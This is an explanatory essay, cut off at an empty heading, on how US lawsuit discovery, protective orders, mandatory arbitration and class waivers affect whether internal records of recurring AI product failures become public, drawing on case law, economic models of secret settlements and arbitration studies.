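# Litigation discovery as a source of knowledge about systemic AI failures

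## How lawsuits bring company records to light, and how contract terms can prevent it

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give relevant documents, data and sworn testimony to the other. Its official purpose is to prepare a case for trial, but it has also been one of the main ways outsiders learn what a company knew about its own product. Lawyers who sued cigarette makers, carmakers and social media companies obtained internal records that changed what the public knew about those industries.

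AI companies now face lawsuits too, but the terms of many AI products take away the user's right to sue in court. A mandatory arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead. It usually comes with a class waiver, by which the user gives up the right to join a class action, a single lawsuit brought on behalf of many people with the same complaint. People disagree about how much the public loses through such terms, partly because they disagree about how well other sources of information can replace what lawsuits reveal. Two possible substitutes don't require anyone to sue. Incident databases are public collections of reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, mostly drawn from news. Mandatory incident reports are reports of specified kinds of failure that companies must by law send to a public authority.

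### Why one user's chat log is not enough

A systemic AI failure is a fault in a model or its design that recurs across many users because they all use the same system. Suppose parents ask a chatbot for the right dose of a children's medicine and give the child's weight in pounds, but the chatbot sometimes treats the figure as kilograms. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the dose it gives is then more than twice the correct one. Every parent who asks this question runs the same risk, because the same model answers them all.

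The parent whose child fell ill has the chat log, which proves that the chatbot gave a wrong answer once. But chatbots normally generate their replies with an element of chance, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. The log doesn't show whether the error was a rare accident or happens in one such conversation out of fifty. Asking the chatbot the same question a few hundred more times would be worth doing, but the company may have changed the model since. The log also doesn't show what the company knew, such as whether its testers saw the error before release or how managers replied when an engineer proposed a fix. The evidence on both points is in the company's test results, internal messages and stored conversations with other users.

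### From complaint to trial

A federal civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint that describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for relief, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, or can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, for instance because the law recognizes no such claim. A company with an arbitration clause can also file a motion to compel arbitration, which asks the court to send the lawsuit to arbitration under the contract. Companies normally file this motion early, before they have handed anything over.

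If the case stays in court, the judge usually sets a schedule for discovery. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide from the federal courts' research center, states that a party is presumptively entitled to all material information in the opponent's control, "so long as the requesting party knows how to ask for it." Lawyers unfamiliar with an AI company do not know what its test suites are called or which team ran them, and they may spend much of early discovery finding out. The federal rules also tell judges to keep discovery in proportion to the needs of the case. One factor is the amount of money at stake, so a dispute over a $20 subscription is unlikely to justify a search through millions of conversations.

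Most of these records come to light through document requests. FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34* reproduces the governing rule, which allows a party or its representative to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents and electronically stored information, including data compilations. For AI, the words "test" and "sample" matter as much as "copy". In the dosing case, the parent's lawyers could ask for the pre-release test results and the messages about them. They could also hire an expert to sample stored conversations about medicines and count how often the unit error occurs, which no single user can do from outside the company. The company would probably object on grounds of other users' privacy, and the judge would have to decide.

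Lawyers can also take depositions, in which a witness answers questions under oath before trial and a court reporter makes a word-for-word transcript. For example, lawyers can ask an engineer who wrote "known issue" in a message who knew about the problem and since when. No judge is present, and journalists have no right to attend.

After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A judge can grant it when the facts are not in real dispute and the law clearly favors one side. According to U.S. Courts, the vast majority of civil cases end before trial, through summary judgment or a settlement. In the few that go to trial, the lawyers present their evidence in open court.

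Most other countries give private litigants much less access to the other side's evidence than the United States does. In Germany and France, the judge directs the gathering of evidence, a party generally has to identify the particular documents it wants, and lawyers do not question the other side's employees under oath before trial. English courts require more disclosure, but pretrial depositions are rare. A 2024 European Union directive on defective products, which covers software, provides for some court-ordered disclosure once a claimant has made a plausible case, but this is still much narrower than American practice. If a private lawsuit brings an AI company's internal records to light, it will therefore most likely happen in the United States.

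### Three steps before the public learns anything

The public learns from discovery only if three separate things happen: someone brings a claim, the company produces the records, and the records become public.

A claim requires someone who knows that an AI system caused the harm and a lawyer who thinks the case is worth the cost. The parent in the example knows the child is sick and has the log. But if a hiring model wrongly screens out a job applicant, the applicant may not know that a model was involved.

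A lawsuit may not bring a company's records to light. The judge may dismiss the complaint or send it to arbitration, or the company may settle before it has handed over anything of interest. A plaintiff who accepts a good offer in the second month has done nothing wrong, but the company's test results stay undisclosed.

Documents produced in discovery do not automatically become public. Reagan explains that parties once filed discovery with the court, which made it part of a record that the public had a presumptive right to see. Courts no longer routinely accept it, so the parties keep the material themselves. *Discovery materials*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the public has no common-law or constitutional right to discovery that was neither filed with a court nor used at trial.

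A plaintiff who receives company records may by default share them with anyone, including reporters. To prevent this, companies ask for a protective order, a court order limiting who may see material produced in discovery. The company must show good cause, meaning that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury. A business can seldom meet this standard by showing embarrassment alone. In cases with many documents, however, judges often issue blanket orders, which let the company mark its own documents confidential if it believes in good faith that they qualify. The judge then reviews a particular document only if someone challenges the marking.

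Courts enforce these protective orders. Reagan describes litigation against the drugmaker Eli Lilly in which an expert witness wanted to spread confidential company documents. The expert encouraged an attorney to subpoena them through a marginally related case, then handed them over without first giving Lilly the chance to object, as the protective order required. The attorney passed them to the news media. In 2010 an appeals court upheld an injunction against distributing the documents further and an order to return them.

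Records mostly become public when lawyers use them in court. A strong presumption of public access covers evidence that a court admits at trial or considers in deciding the merits, so an internal memo that a plaintiff attaches to a summary judgment brief has a fair chance of becoming public. U.S. Courts describes PACER, an online service where anyone can read most federal filings. Courts can keep a filed document out of the public record by sealing it, the subject of the Federal Judicial Center's *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings*. News organizations can ask to intervene in a case to challenge a protective order, and courts often find that they have standing to do so. The amount of discovery that still stays secret in court matters to the dispute over arbitration, because the more courts keep secret, the less secrecy arbitration adds.

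### Why shared discovery exposes patterns

Most people who received the wrong dose in the example will have suffered little harm, and few will have thought of suing. Class actions are meant for people in this position. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Arbitration Act and Class Action Waivers* (2024) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that small recoveries give no individual a reason to sue alone, and that a class action solves this by combining them into an amount worth a lawyer's work.

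A class action also makes the company's data on all its users plainly relevant, because the lawyers must show that class members share common questions, which puts at issue from the start whether the fault recurs. In an individual suit, the company can argue that other people's conversations are irrelevant. But a judge must approve a class before it can go ahead, and the requirements are strict enough that most claims fail them in practice, as the U.S. Supreme Court has remarked. Personal injury claims fit especially badly because each person's injury has its own history.

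Injury claims usually go through a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages separate lawsuits on a shared question, with shared discovery. The federal version is multidistrict litigation, in which a panel of judges can use a 1968 statute to transfer cases with common questions of fact to a single district court for pretrial proceedings. HSF Kramer's *New Mass Tort Procedural Rules Have Taken Effect* (2025) reports that these proceedings now cover more than half of all pending civil cases in federal court. They had no procedural rule of their own until Rule 16.1 took effect on December 1, 2025.

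In such a proceeding the company can produce its records once for all the plaintiffs, whose lawyers share the reading and the cost of experts. If fifty complaints describe the same sequence of events, the company will find it harder to dismiss each one as an isolated incident, and the judge will have more reason to order it to produce data about users who never sued. Records from one case can also be used in another. Reagan cites a Connecticut antitrust case in which the judge changed a protective order so that an outside party could use the discovery in similar litigation.

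Lawyers for one badly injured person can ask for records of similar incidents even without a class action or a coordinated proceeding, and judges often allow it. They need enough money at stake to pay for the work, and a court with the power to order the company to produce the records.

### What happens in arbitration

In arbitration, a private organization administers the dispute and a private arbitrator decides it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is the main provider in consumer disputes, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Using the AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*. The AAA appoints a single arbitrator from its roster unless the contract provides otherwise or the parties agree on someone.

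The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025) require the parties to exchange the documents they intend to rely on and to name their witnesses. A company would not rely on a test report showing that it knew about the dosing error, so the parent must ask the arbitrator for it. The arbitrator may order production of documents that the parent reasonably believes to exist and to be "relevant and material to the outcome of disputed issues," and may also allow depositions. The arbitrator can therefore permit extensive discovery, but is instructed to keep the exchange efficient and economical, and in a small case has little reason to order a search of company-wide data. Many consumer cases are decided on documents alone, without a hearing. The AAA considered raising the threshold for such decisions from $25,000 to $50,000 but left it at $25,000, as Consumer Financial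 Services Law Monitor's *AAA Unveils Significant Revisions to Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025) reports.

Arbitration has no equivalent of a court's public docket, the list of cases and filings that anyone may consult. Filings go to the arbitration provider, the arbitrator and the other side. Under the AAA rules, the arbitrator and the AAA must keep hearings private unless the law provides otherwise, and there is no transcript unless a party arranges and pays for one. The text of that rule does not stop the user from discussing the case, but the contract may, and the arbitrator can impose confidentiality conditions on any documents exchanged. So if a parent obtained the test report and won, the next parent's lawyer would find little public record of the case.

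Some plaintiffs' lawyers have responded to class waivers with mass arbitration, filing hundreds or thousands of similar individual claims together against one company. This gives the company a reason to negotiate, since it may owe fees on every claim. But the claims remain individual and private, and filing them creates no public record of the evidence.

### Why courts enforce the clauses

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless there are grounds, such as fraud or duress, that would invalidate any contract. Three Supreme Court decisions established that this rule generally covers agreements with class waivers too.

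AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones that came free with their service. Their contract required individual arbitration, and California courts at the time often refused to enforce such terms in consumer contracts when the sums were small and the customer alleged a deliberate scheme to cheat many people. In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides a state rule that enforces such arbitration clauses only if class procedures are available.

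In his majority opinion, Justice Scalia imagined a state court refusing to enforce consumer arbitration agreements that lack court-monitored discovery. He called this an "obvious illustration" of a rule that the act would displace. Such a court, he wrote, might reason that giving up full discovery "would enable companies to hide their wrongdoing." Although the passage is an example and not the holding, it leaves states little room to require court-style discovery in consumer arbitration, even if their judges share the concern about hidden records.

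AT&T's arbitration clause was generous to customers. The company paid the costs of any nonfrivolous claim, and a customer who won more than its last written offer would get at least $7,500. The trial judge thought customers were probably better off under the clause than in a class action, but refused to enforce it because AT&T had not shown that individual arbitration would deter misconduct as class actions do. Similarly, a customer could be well compensated under such a clause without anyone outside the company learning how many other customers it had charged.

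In *American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), merchants accused American Express of violating antitrust law. An economist estimated that the expert analysis they needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while the most any one of them could recover was $38,549. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a class action waiver is enforceable even when proving a federal claim individually would cost more than the claimant could recover. Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that the contract's confidentiality provision also kept merchants from informally arranging to share one expert report. Proving that an AI model fails repeatedly is likely to require an expert too, so users with small claims would also face costs higher than what they could recover.

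In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court held that employers may enforce waivers of class and collective actions in arbitration agreements against employees, despite the federal law that protects workers' right to act together (Congressional Research Service, *An Epic Decision from the Supreme Court*, 2018).

Under these rulings, a user can still raise ordinary contract defenses, such as that no agreement was formed or that its terms were unconscionable for reasons unrelated to arbitration. An arbitration clause also generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so state attorneys general and injured people who never used the product can generally still sue. Congress can also change the statute, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and sexual harassment. A broader bill, the FAIR Act of 2023, would have voided advance arbitration agreements and class waivers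 in consumer, employment, antitrust and civil rights disputes, but it did not pass.

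## The case that arbitration and class waivers hide recurring failures

Shapira (2020), in *Law and Reputation*, argues that the debate over arbitration clauses focuses too much on the two sides of a dispute and should ask how the clauses affect the market as a whole. Critics usually say the clauses treat customers unfairly, and defenders usually reply that arbitration is quicker and cheaper for everyone. On Shapira's view, a lawsuit produces information that many other people use, most of whom have no part in the case.

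### What other people learn from a lawsuit

Shapira argues that a company with a bad product loses customers only if they hear about the fault and can judge how serious it is. Test results and sworn testimony from lawsuits help them tell bad luck from carelessness. Because reputational penalties depend partly on what lawsuits reveal, Shapira warns that cutting back litigation may make these penalties harder to impose too. People who want fewer lawsuits often expect reputation to discipline companies instead.

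Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that injury suits are sometimes the only way to encourage safety, at least where manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product. She is answering academics who object to "regulation by litigation" and would leave product safety to government agencies. An agency that doesn't know about a fault can't order a company to fix it, but a lawyer with an injured client has a reason to look for the fault and the power to demand records. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, likewise argues that such suits can uncover information that leads to new safety rules.

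Wagner's argument depends on faults being hidden. Outside researchers can test a public chatbot and may find a fault without a lawsuit, but they would still lack the company's own records.

### Claims that nobody files

None of this information appears unless someone brings a claim. Resnik, Garlock and Wang (2020), in *Collective Preclusion and Inaccessible Arbitration*, counted the arbitration claims against AT&T, the company that won the *Concepcion* case. Between 2009 and 2019, AT&T had between 85 and 165 million wireless customers, and about 90 people a year filed a claim, or at most about one customer in a million. The count doesn't measure how many customers had a good claim, and AT&T's relatively generous clause may have encouraged it to settle complaints early. Even so, outsiders can't learn much about how AT&T treats its customers from 90 claims a year.

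Resnik and colleagues describe group lawsuits as "information-forcing". Class members receive notices about a case they may never have heard of, and a large number of similar claims attracts reporters and more plaintiffs. Some companies also try to silence the few customers who do arbitrate. News of even one award can lead to a mass arbitration. In 2019 American Express told its cardholders that neither side could disclose the content or outcome of an arbitration, except to a government authority. Courts have refused to enforce some terms of this kind and upheld others.

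Estlund (2018), in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, estimated how many claims go missing in employment disputes, where many workers can still sue and so provide a comparison. She cites a 2017 survey that found about 60 million American workers were subject to mandatory arbitration. She estimated how many claims other workers took to court and scaled that number to the 60 million. She calculated that these workers would file between 320,000 and 727,000 arbitration claims a year if arbitration were as accessible as court. She estimated the actual number at 5,126 by doubling the average yearly caseload of the American Arbitration Association, the provider named in about half of these agreements. On these figures, workers file less than 2 percent of the expected claims.

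More than half of the court claims in this calculation come from the assumption that 7,000 federal wage suits covered 50 workers each. But counting each of those suits as one claim raises the share that workers file to only 2 to 4 percent. Employers with arbitration clauses might also break the law less often, or settle more grievances internally. Estlund knows of no data on the first possibility and doubts that the second explains more than a fraction of the gap.

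Her own explanation is that lawyers turn these cases down. Even when a case can go to court, employment lawyers accept only about 10 percent of the people who approach them. They can expect less money in arbitration, where the median award to a winning employee was $36,500, compared with $176,426 in federal discrimination cases, although scholars dispute how comparable these figures are. A lawyer's letter threatening a claim also puts little pressure on the company, because it faces no jury and less publicity.

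Gilles (2019) told a House subcommittee in *Justice Denied* that "class-banning forced arbitration clauses" have pernicious effects on consumers, employees and small businesses. The ban on class actions matters most when each person has lost only a little.

### A $60 loss and 200,000 users

In an invented example, an AI bookkeeping service sends out a faulty update that pays some bills twice. Before the company fixes it, 200,000 users lose $60 each in bank charges, a total of $12 million. To prove that the update caused the losses, experts would have to examine the company's code, test records and logs, at a cost of $1.5 million.

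A user who claimed alone would have to spend $1.5 million to recover $60. In a class action that won the full $12 million, lawyers with a 25 percent fee would receive $3 million, twice the cost of the proof. The users would share the remaining $9 million, or $45 each. If the lawyers pay the experts out of their fee, they need a better than even chance of winning, even before counting their own time. They can accept a lower chance if the court repays their expenses from the award.

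Some failures are too small even for a class action. If the update had cost each user $20, the award would be $4 million and the fee $1 million, less than the cost of the proof. No lawyer paid this way would take the case, with or without a class waiver. The waiver therefore matters when each person loses too little to sue alone but the total loss is large enough for the lawyer's fee to cover the cost of the proof.

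Suppose 40 users file arbitration claims anyway, without an expert. Each of 40 arbitrators sees one user with one doubled payment. The company suggests that the user probably entered the bill twice, which is believable in a single case. No arbitrator has any reason to know about the other 39 claims, and only the company has all 40 files. If the same users had sued in a court with a searchable docket, anyone could have found 40 complaints about doubled payments, all from the weeks after one update. The company's explanation would be much harder to believe, and a lawyer who read the complaints might start preparing a class action.

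In practice, the difference would probably be smaller. People usually take a $60 dispute to a small claims court, whose records may be hard to search. A few states, including California, also require arbitration providers to publish data about consumer cases. An outsider might learn from these data that 40 people had filed claims against the company and how much they won, but probably not that the software had paid their bills twice.

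### What silence is worth

When a claim is large enough to bring alone, the company may offer to pay the claimant to keep quiet. *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) presents an economic model of such secret lawsuit settlements, with one company and two people it has injured.

At first, neither victim suspects the company. The company knows how likely a court is to hold it liable, while the victims can learn only the range of possibilities. The first victim then finds evidence of the company's involvement and sues. She makes a single demand that sets the sum and whether the settlement will be secret. The company either pays or goes to trial. After a trial, the second victim always learns that she may have a claim too. She is less likely to learn this after an open settlement, and least likely after a secret one.

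Some invented figures show what secrecy is worth to the company. Suppose it expects each lawsuit to cost $100,000 in damages and legal fees. If it refuses the first demand, the trial alerts the second victim and the company pays $200,000 in all. If it settles, it pays the first victim and still faces a chance of a second $100,000 lawsuit, say 80 percent after an open settlement and 20 percent after a secret one. The company would then pay up to $120,000 to settle openly and up to $180,000 to settle in secret. In general, if one lawsuit costs C and the chance that a settlement leads to a second lawsuit is γ, the most the company will pay to settle is (2 − γ) × C.

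So secrecy is worth $60,000 to this company. The first victim can ask for a share of that, but she can't be sure of getting all of it because she doesn't know exactly how weak the company's position is. The second victim's chance of bringing a claim falls from 80 to 20 percent. Daughety and Reinganum find that the first victim gains less from secrecy than the second loses, and that the company gains on average. The parties also spend less on trials overall. Outsiders can infer little from a secret settlement, because both moderately exposed companies and the worst offenders settle secretly.

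These results hold only if secrecy reduces publicity and the company is equally at fault in both cases. If secret settlements attracted more attention than open ones, the results would reverse. If the company's fault in one case has no bearing on the other, plaintiffs as a group may do better with secrecy. The equal-fault condition fits AI products well because one faulty model can injure many users in the same way.

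The model also assumes that the victims can't combine their cases in a class action, which a class waiver rules out by contract. Finally, it assumes that each claim is worth bringing alone, so it doesn't cover the $60 loss.

Applying the model to arbitration means extending it. Secret settlements and confidential arbitration both make it harder for victims to learn about each other. But a company that settles has to pay the first victim for her silence, while a confidentiality term in an arbitration clause requires that silence in advance, with no extra payment.

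### When secrecy makes products less safe

The 2002 article argues only informally that secrecy weakens a company's reason to invest in safety. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) includes the investment decision in a second, two-period model.

In the first period, a company without competitors acquires a technology and sells a product made with it. Nobody, including the company, yet knows how often the product will injure people. Injured customers then complain. Each knows only about her own injury, so only the company can add up the complaints and work out the injury rate.

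At the start of the second period, the company decides whether to keep the technology or pay for a new one whose safety is again unknown. If it has committed to openness, customers know the old technology's injury rate too. If it settles in secret, they see only whether it kept the technology and what it now charges.

The company replaces the technology if its injury rate exceeds the average for new technologies by more than t/(N × L), where t is the cost of a replacement, N is the number of customers, and L is the total cost of one injury, including the average cost of settling claims. Secrecy lowers L because customers who can't compare their cases can less often prove what injured them, so there are fewer claims to settle. The company then tolerates a higher injury rate before it replaces the technology.

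Suppose new technologies injure 1 percent of customers on average, the company has 100,000 customers, and a replacement costs $10 million. Suppose also that each injury costs $13,000 in total under openness and $11,000 under secrecy. An open company would replace any technology that injures more than about 1.77 percent of customers, while a secretive one would do so only above about 1.91 percent. The difference is small because secrecy reduces only the settlement costs. The company still bears the full cost of the harm, since customers in the model work out how risky the product is and pay less for a riskier one.

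Secrecy also lowers safety in another way, even if victims can prove their cases just as often. A company with a safer product charges more for it, but customers can't check that it is safer, and some refuse to pay the higher price. In the main version of the model, the safest products lose the most sales, so the average safety of what people buy falls.

These lost sales can make a company prefer openness. If secrecy doesn't reduce the number of claims that victims can prove, the company would pay an outside auditor to confirm that it is open. The more claims secrecy defeats, the less the company would pay for the audit, and at some point it may prefer secrecy even if the audit were free.

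In this model, lower safety doesn't always leave people worse off. If only customers get hurt, secrecy can benefit the company without making customers worse off, partly because settling claims is expensive. If bystanders get hurt as well, the company keeps dangerous technologies too long under either policy, because neither its prices nor its legal costs fully reflect bystanders' losses.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. In the model, the company has no competitors and must pay for injuries its product causes even if it was not careless. It also can't limit its liability by contract, which many AI companies try to do. Most importantly, the model assumes that customers know the company settles in secret and become wary. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, by law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026), cites a study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users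 clicked through to the terms. Users who don't suspect a problem won't pay less for a riskier product, so secrecy might reduce safety by more than the model implies.

### Questions that courts never decide

Newman and Sawicki also argue that arbitration clauses and similar terms can "stunt and distort" the law's development. American judges develop much of negligence and contract law case by case, and they settle unclear points in statutes the same way. If users' disputes with AI companies go to private arbitration, or nobody brings them, judges get fewer chances to decide questions such as how carefully a company must test a chatbot. About half of the 86 generative AI products in Newman and Sawicki's survey have arbitration clauses.

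Legislators may also lose a reason to act when disputes go to private arbitration. Congress passed the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, in 1914 in response to Supreme Court decisions that favored defendants. Opponents could read those decisions and campaign against them, which they could hardly have done with private arbitration awards.

The professors' example is a set of deals that Google, Microsoft and Amazon made with the startups Character AI, Inflection AI and Adept AI. Each startup then stopped working on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that might have competed with the bigger companies' own. If the deals broke antitrust law, users would be left to sue, because federal agencies have not brought a case, state attorneys general have little money, and the startups agreed to the deals. But all three startups' terms require users to arbitrate and bar class actions.

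This argument is partly a forecast, and it applies mainly to disputes between AI companies and their own users, since judges can still develop the law in lawsuits brought by non-users. A ban on class waivers would not solve the whole problem, because, as Newman and Sawicki point out, other contract terms remove negligence claims or limit damages to $100 or less.

### Which failures should stay hidden

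If these arguments are right, class waivers should hide small, widespread losses most, because no single user can afford to prove them, and deaths and serious injuries least. A family whose child has died may have a claim worth millions of dollars, which is enough to pay for experts and for a fight over whether the case belongs in court. Deaths and serious injuries should therefore be common in the lawsuits that users and their families bring against AI companies, and small losses should be rare, however often they occur.

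This pattern could appear even without waivers, since people seldom sue over small losses in any industry. A better test would check whether AI products without waivers face more class actions over small losses than similar products with them. Even this comparison could mislead, because companies that expect such lawsuits have more reason to adopt waivers.

The prediction is also weaker for arbitration clauses than for class waivers. Lawyers are more likely to take a large claim, but it may still end up in private arbitration. Resnik and colleagues cite a 2017 case, *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark*, in which the Supreme Court let nursing homes enforce arbitration agreements that relatives had signed on residents' behalf. Many of the employment claims Estlund studied were also worth a lot to the worker, and most still seem to disappear. Damages caps have the opposite effect to class waivers.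 A $100 cap would not reduce a claim for a $60 loss but, if a court enforced it, would remove almost all the value of a claim for a serious injury.

Large losses can also stay hidden when the victim doesn't know the cause, as when a hiring model wrongly screens out a job applicant. In Daughety and Reinganum's 2002 model, this applicant would be the second victim, who may learn the cause only if the first victim's case becomes public.

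## The case for arbitration and for keeping discovery private

Defenders of arbitration can accept that lawsuits sometimes inform the public and still deny that informing the public is a court's job. Courts make people hand over private papers so that a judge or jury can decide a dispute fairly. If the public needs to know how often an AI model recommends wrong drug doses, a legislature can require every company to report it, including companies nobody has sued. On this view, discovery is also a poor way to inform the public, because what it reveals depends on who got hurt and what their lawyer thought to ask for.

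### What discovery is for

In the 1970s two newspapers in Washington State ran eleven articles about a spiritual leader named Rhinehart, whose followers believed he could communicate with the dead. Rhinehart and his group, which had fewer than 1,000 members, sued for defamation and said they had lost members and donations. The newspapers asked for the names of members and donors, and said they intended to use what they learned in future articles. Members swore that they had faced threats and assaults, and that publishing the donor lists would bring more.

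In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court upheld a protective order that barred newspapers from publishing what they learned through discovery about a group's finances, members or donors. The trial judge had also ordered the group to name its donors. Justice Powell wrote that the "sole purpose" of liberal discovery is to help the two sides prepare and try their case, or settle it. The newspapers could get the names only because a court had forced the group to disclose them, so the court could also limit their use. Pretrial depositions had never been open to the public, and the newspapers could still publish the same facts if their reporters found them some other way.

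In this case, secrecy protected the people who had sued, which counts against the view that it favors large companies. Washington's supreme court had worried that people would give up legitimate claims to avoid publicity. Someone who sues over a chatbot's advice about depression is in a similar position, since the company will probably ask for medical records and the rest of the user's conversations. Other users, who never chose to go to court, also have privacy interests. A judge has already ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case.

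The ruling covers orders that a judge enters for good cause and that apply only to pretrial discovery, so it is narrower than its defenders sometimes suggest. The Supreme Court also called discovery "a matter of legislative grace", so legislators who want discovery to inform the public can write the rules that way.

### Confidentiality as a bargain

The best-known defense of existing practice is *Confidentiality, Protective Orders, and Public Access to the Courts*, a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article by Arthur Miller, then a Harvard law professor. Plaintiffs' lawyers were campaigning for limits on court secrecy, and Miller replied that they had anecdotes but no data. He doubted that protective orders were hiding dangers to public health, and he thought judges could already weigh the public interest when deciding whether a company had shown good cause for an order.

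Miller's practical argument has held up better. A company that expects its documents to reach competitors and reporters will fight every request for them, and a judge who can't promise confidentiality may refuse the request. Miller warned that the net effect might be "a constriction in the flow of litigation information, not an expansion" (quoted in Engstrom, Engstrom et al., 2024, *Secrecy by Stipulation*).

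Many plaintiffs' lawyers behave as if he were right. They often agree to a protective order because they want the documents quickly and would rather spend their time on something else. Reagan describes these orders as greasing the wheels of discovery. The client gets the evidence sooner, but the order keeps it from people outside the case who might have learned from it.

Engstrom and colleagues don't accept the prediction that judges would refuse discovery. They argue that any harm from disclosure serious enough to justify withholding a document from the other side would also be good cause for a protective order. This seems right for any single document, but arguing about documents one by one could still be very expensive in a case with a million of them.

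AI companies have some secrets that deserve protection. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would show how weak the safeguards were, but it would also teach readers how to get past them. Training methods are valuable to competitors. The case for hiding how often a chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms is much weaker, because a rival can't do much with that number and embarrassment is seldom good cause for a protective order.

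Richard Marcus, another scholar of civil procedure, worried in 1991 that opening discovery to the public could drive some people out of court because they would rather settle their disputes in private. An AI company can do this by adding an arbitration clause to its terms of service. About half of the products in Newman and Sawicki's survey have no such clause, so many more could adopt one. A law that opened court records without addressing arbitration could therefore push more disputes into arbitration and leave the public with less information.

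Abner Mikva, a judge who favored limits on protective orders, told the Senate that a company unable to count on secrecy might make a generous settlement offer before discovery began. He saw this as an argument for reform because cases would end sooner. But the public would learn nothing from such a case, because the records would never leave the company.

### When documents mislead

Internal records show what employees knew, suspected or feared, and readers can easily mistake them for proof of what a product did. The standard example is the silicone breast implant litigation.

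In 1984 a San Francisco jury found the manufacturer Dow Corning liable to Maria Stern, who blamed her silicone breast implants for a disease of the immune system. Her lawyers had found internal documents showing that the company had tested the implants very little and that staff worried about leaking gel. The parties later settled, and a protective order kept the documents from the public for years. In December 1991 another jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million. Company documents then reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the press, and in 1992 the FDA took silicone implants off the market for most women. It said it did so because manufacturers had not shown them to be safe, but many people concluded that implants caused disease. Hundreds of thousands of women signed up for a $4.25 billion settlement in 1994, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy the next year.

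The large studies came afterwards. In 1994 researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not, and found no increase in connective-tissue diseases. The federal judge overseeing the coordinated proceeding appointed a panel of neutral scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link. The Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999. The FDA let silicone implants return to general use in 2006.

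Defenders of confidentiality can fairly say that juries and newspapers spread a causal claim before anyone had tested it properly, and frightened many women for no good reason. But the documents were accurate in what they described. The Institute of Medicine found that ruptures and other local complications were common, and the company had tested too little. Keeping the Stern documents secret did nothing to correct the mistaken belief. Epidemiological studies corrected it, and would have done so sooner if they had started in 1984. The FDA has since linked implants, mainly those with textured surfaces, to a rare lymphoma, but most of these women had sued over other diseases.

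For AI, the lesson is mostly about which records to ask for. A message in which an engineer calls the dosing error a "known issue" shows that someone knew about it. Only a count from a proper sample of conversations can show how often the error happens, and even that can't show that a wrong answer made a particular child ill.

### Do customers do better in arbitration?

Defenders of arbitration also argue that it is cheaper and faster for people who bring claims, while class actions pay lawyers well and class members very little. Three sets of figures dominate this dispute.

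The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2015 *Arbitration Study* examined claims about six kinds of financial product, such as credit cards and payday loans, that people or companies filed with the American Arbitration Association from 2010 to 2012. It found 1,847 claims nationwide, or about 600 a year. The Bureau also tracked outcomes for the first two years. Arbitrators decided consumers' claims against companies in 158 cases, and consumers won something in 32 of them, totaling $172,433. Arbitrators decided claims against consumers in 244 cases, and companies won something in 227. Many of those were debt claims, which creditors usually win in court as well. Other cases settled on terms the Bureau could not see.

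The Bureau also collected about 420 class settlements that federal courts approved between 2008 and 2012. In the settlements for which it had payment data, at least 34 million people stood to receive a total of $1.1 billion.

Both sides quote this study. The 32 people who won in arbitration received an average of about $5,400, while the people in the class settlements got about $32 each. Defenders of arbitration like this comparison, which shows that class actions rarely give anyone much money. But hardly any of the 34 million people in the settlements would have filed for arbitration, and many had probably lost less than $100, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have done better there. The Bureau's figures on how class actions end are better evidence for the defenders. Fewer than one in six of the consumer finance class actions it followed led to a class settlement. In about 60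 percent, the person who had filed the case settled alone or withdrew it, which left everyone else with nothing.

David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher's *After the Revolution* (2015) covered a wider range of products. It examined 4,839 consumer cases filed with the American Arbitration Association between 2009 and 2013, using records that California law requires the association to publish. Consumers won roughly a third of the cases that arbitrators decided, and they did worse against companies that arbitrated often. The reason isn't clear from the records. These companies may have better lawyers, or they may settle the strong claims and let only the weak ones reach a decision.

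In 2020, the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform published the numbers most favorable to arbitration. It compared consumer arbitrations at two large providers with consumer cases in federal court. Consumers won about 44 percent of the arbitrations and 30 percent of the court cases. Their average award was about $68,000 in arbitration and $57,000 in court. Arbitration took 299 days, compared with 429 in court.

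The speed advantage is plausible, and it matters to someone who needs the money. The win rates are harder to interpret. They leave out settlements, which is how most disputes end, and a $68,000 average suggests that few of these claims were over small sums such as a $60 bank charge. Similar claims were not randomly assigned to the two systems, and the kinds of cases decided in each probably differ.

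None of these studies tests the complaint that arbitration hides recurring failures. The Bureau tried to address that problem with a 2017 rule that would have barred class waivers in consumer finance and required companies to send it their arbitration records, which it planned to publish with personal details removed. Congress repealed the rule within months.

### Courts keep secrets too

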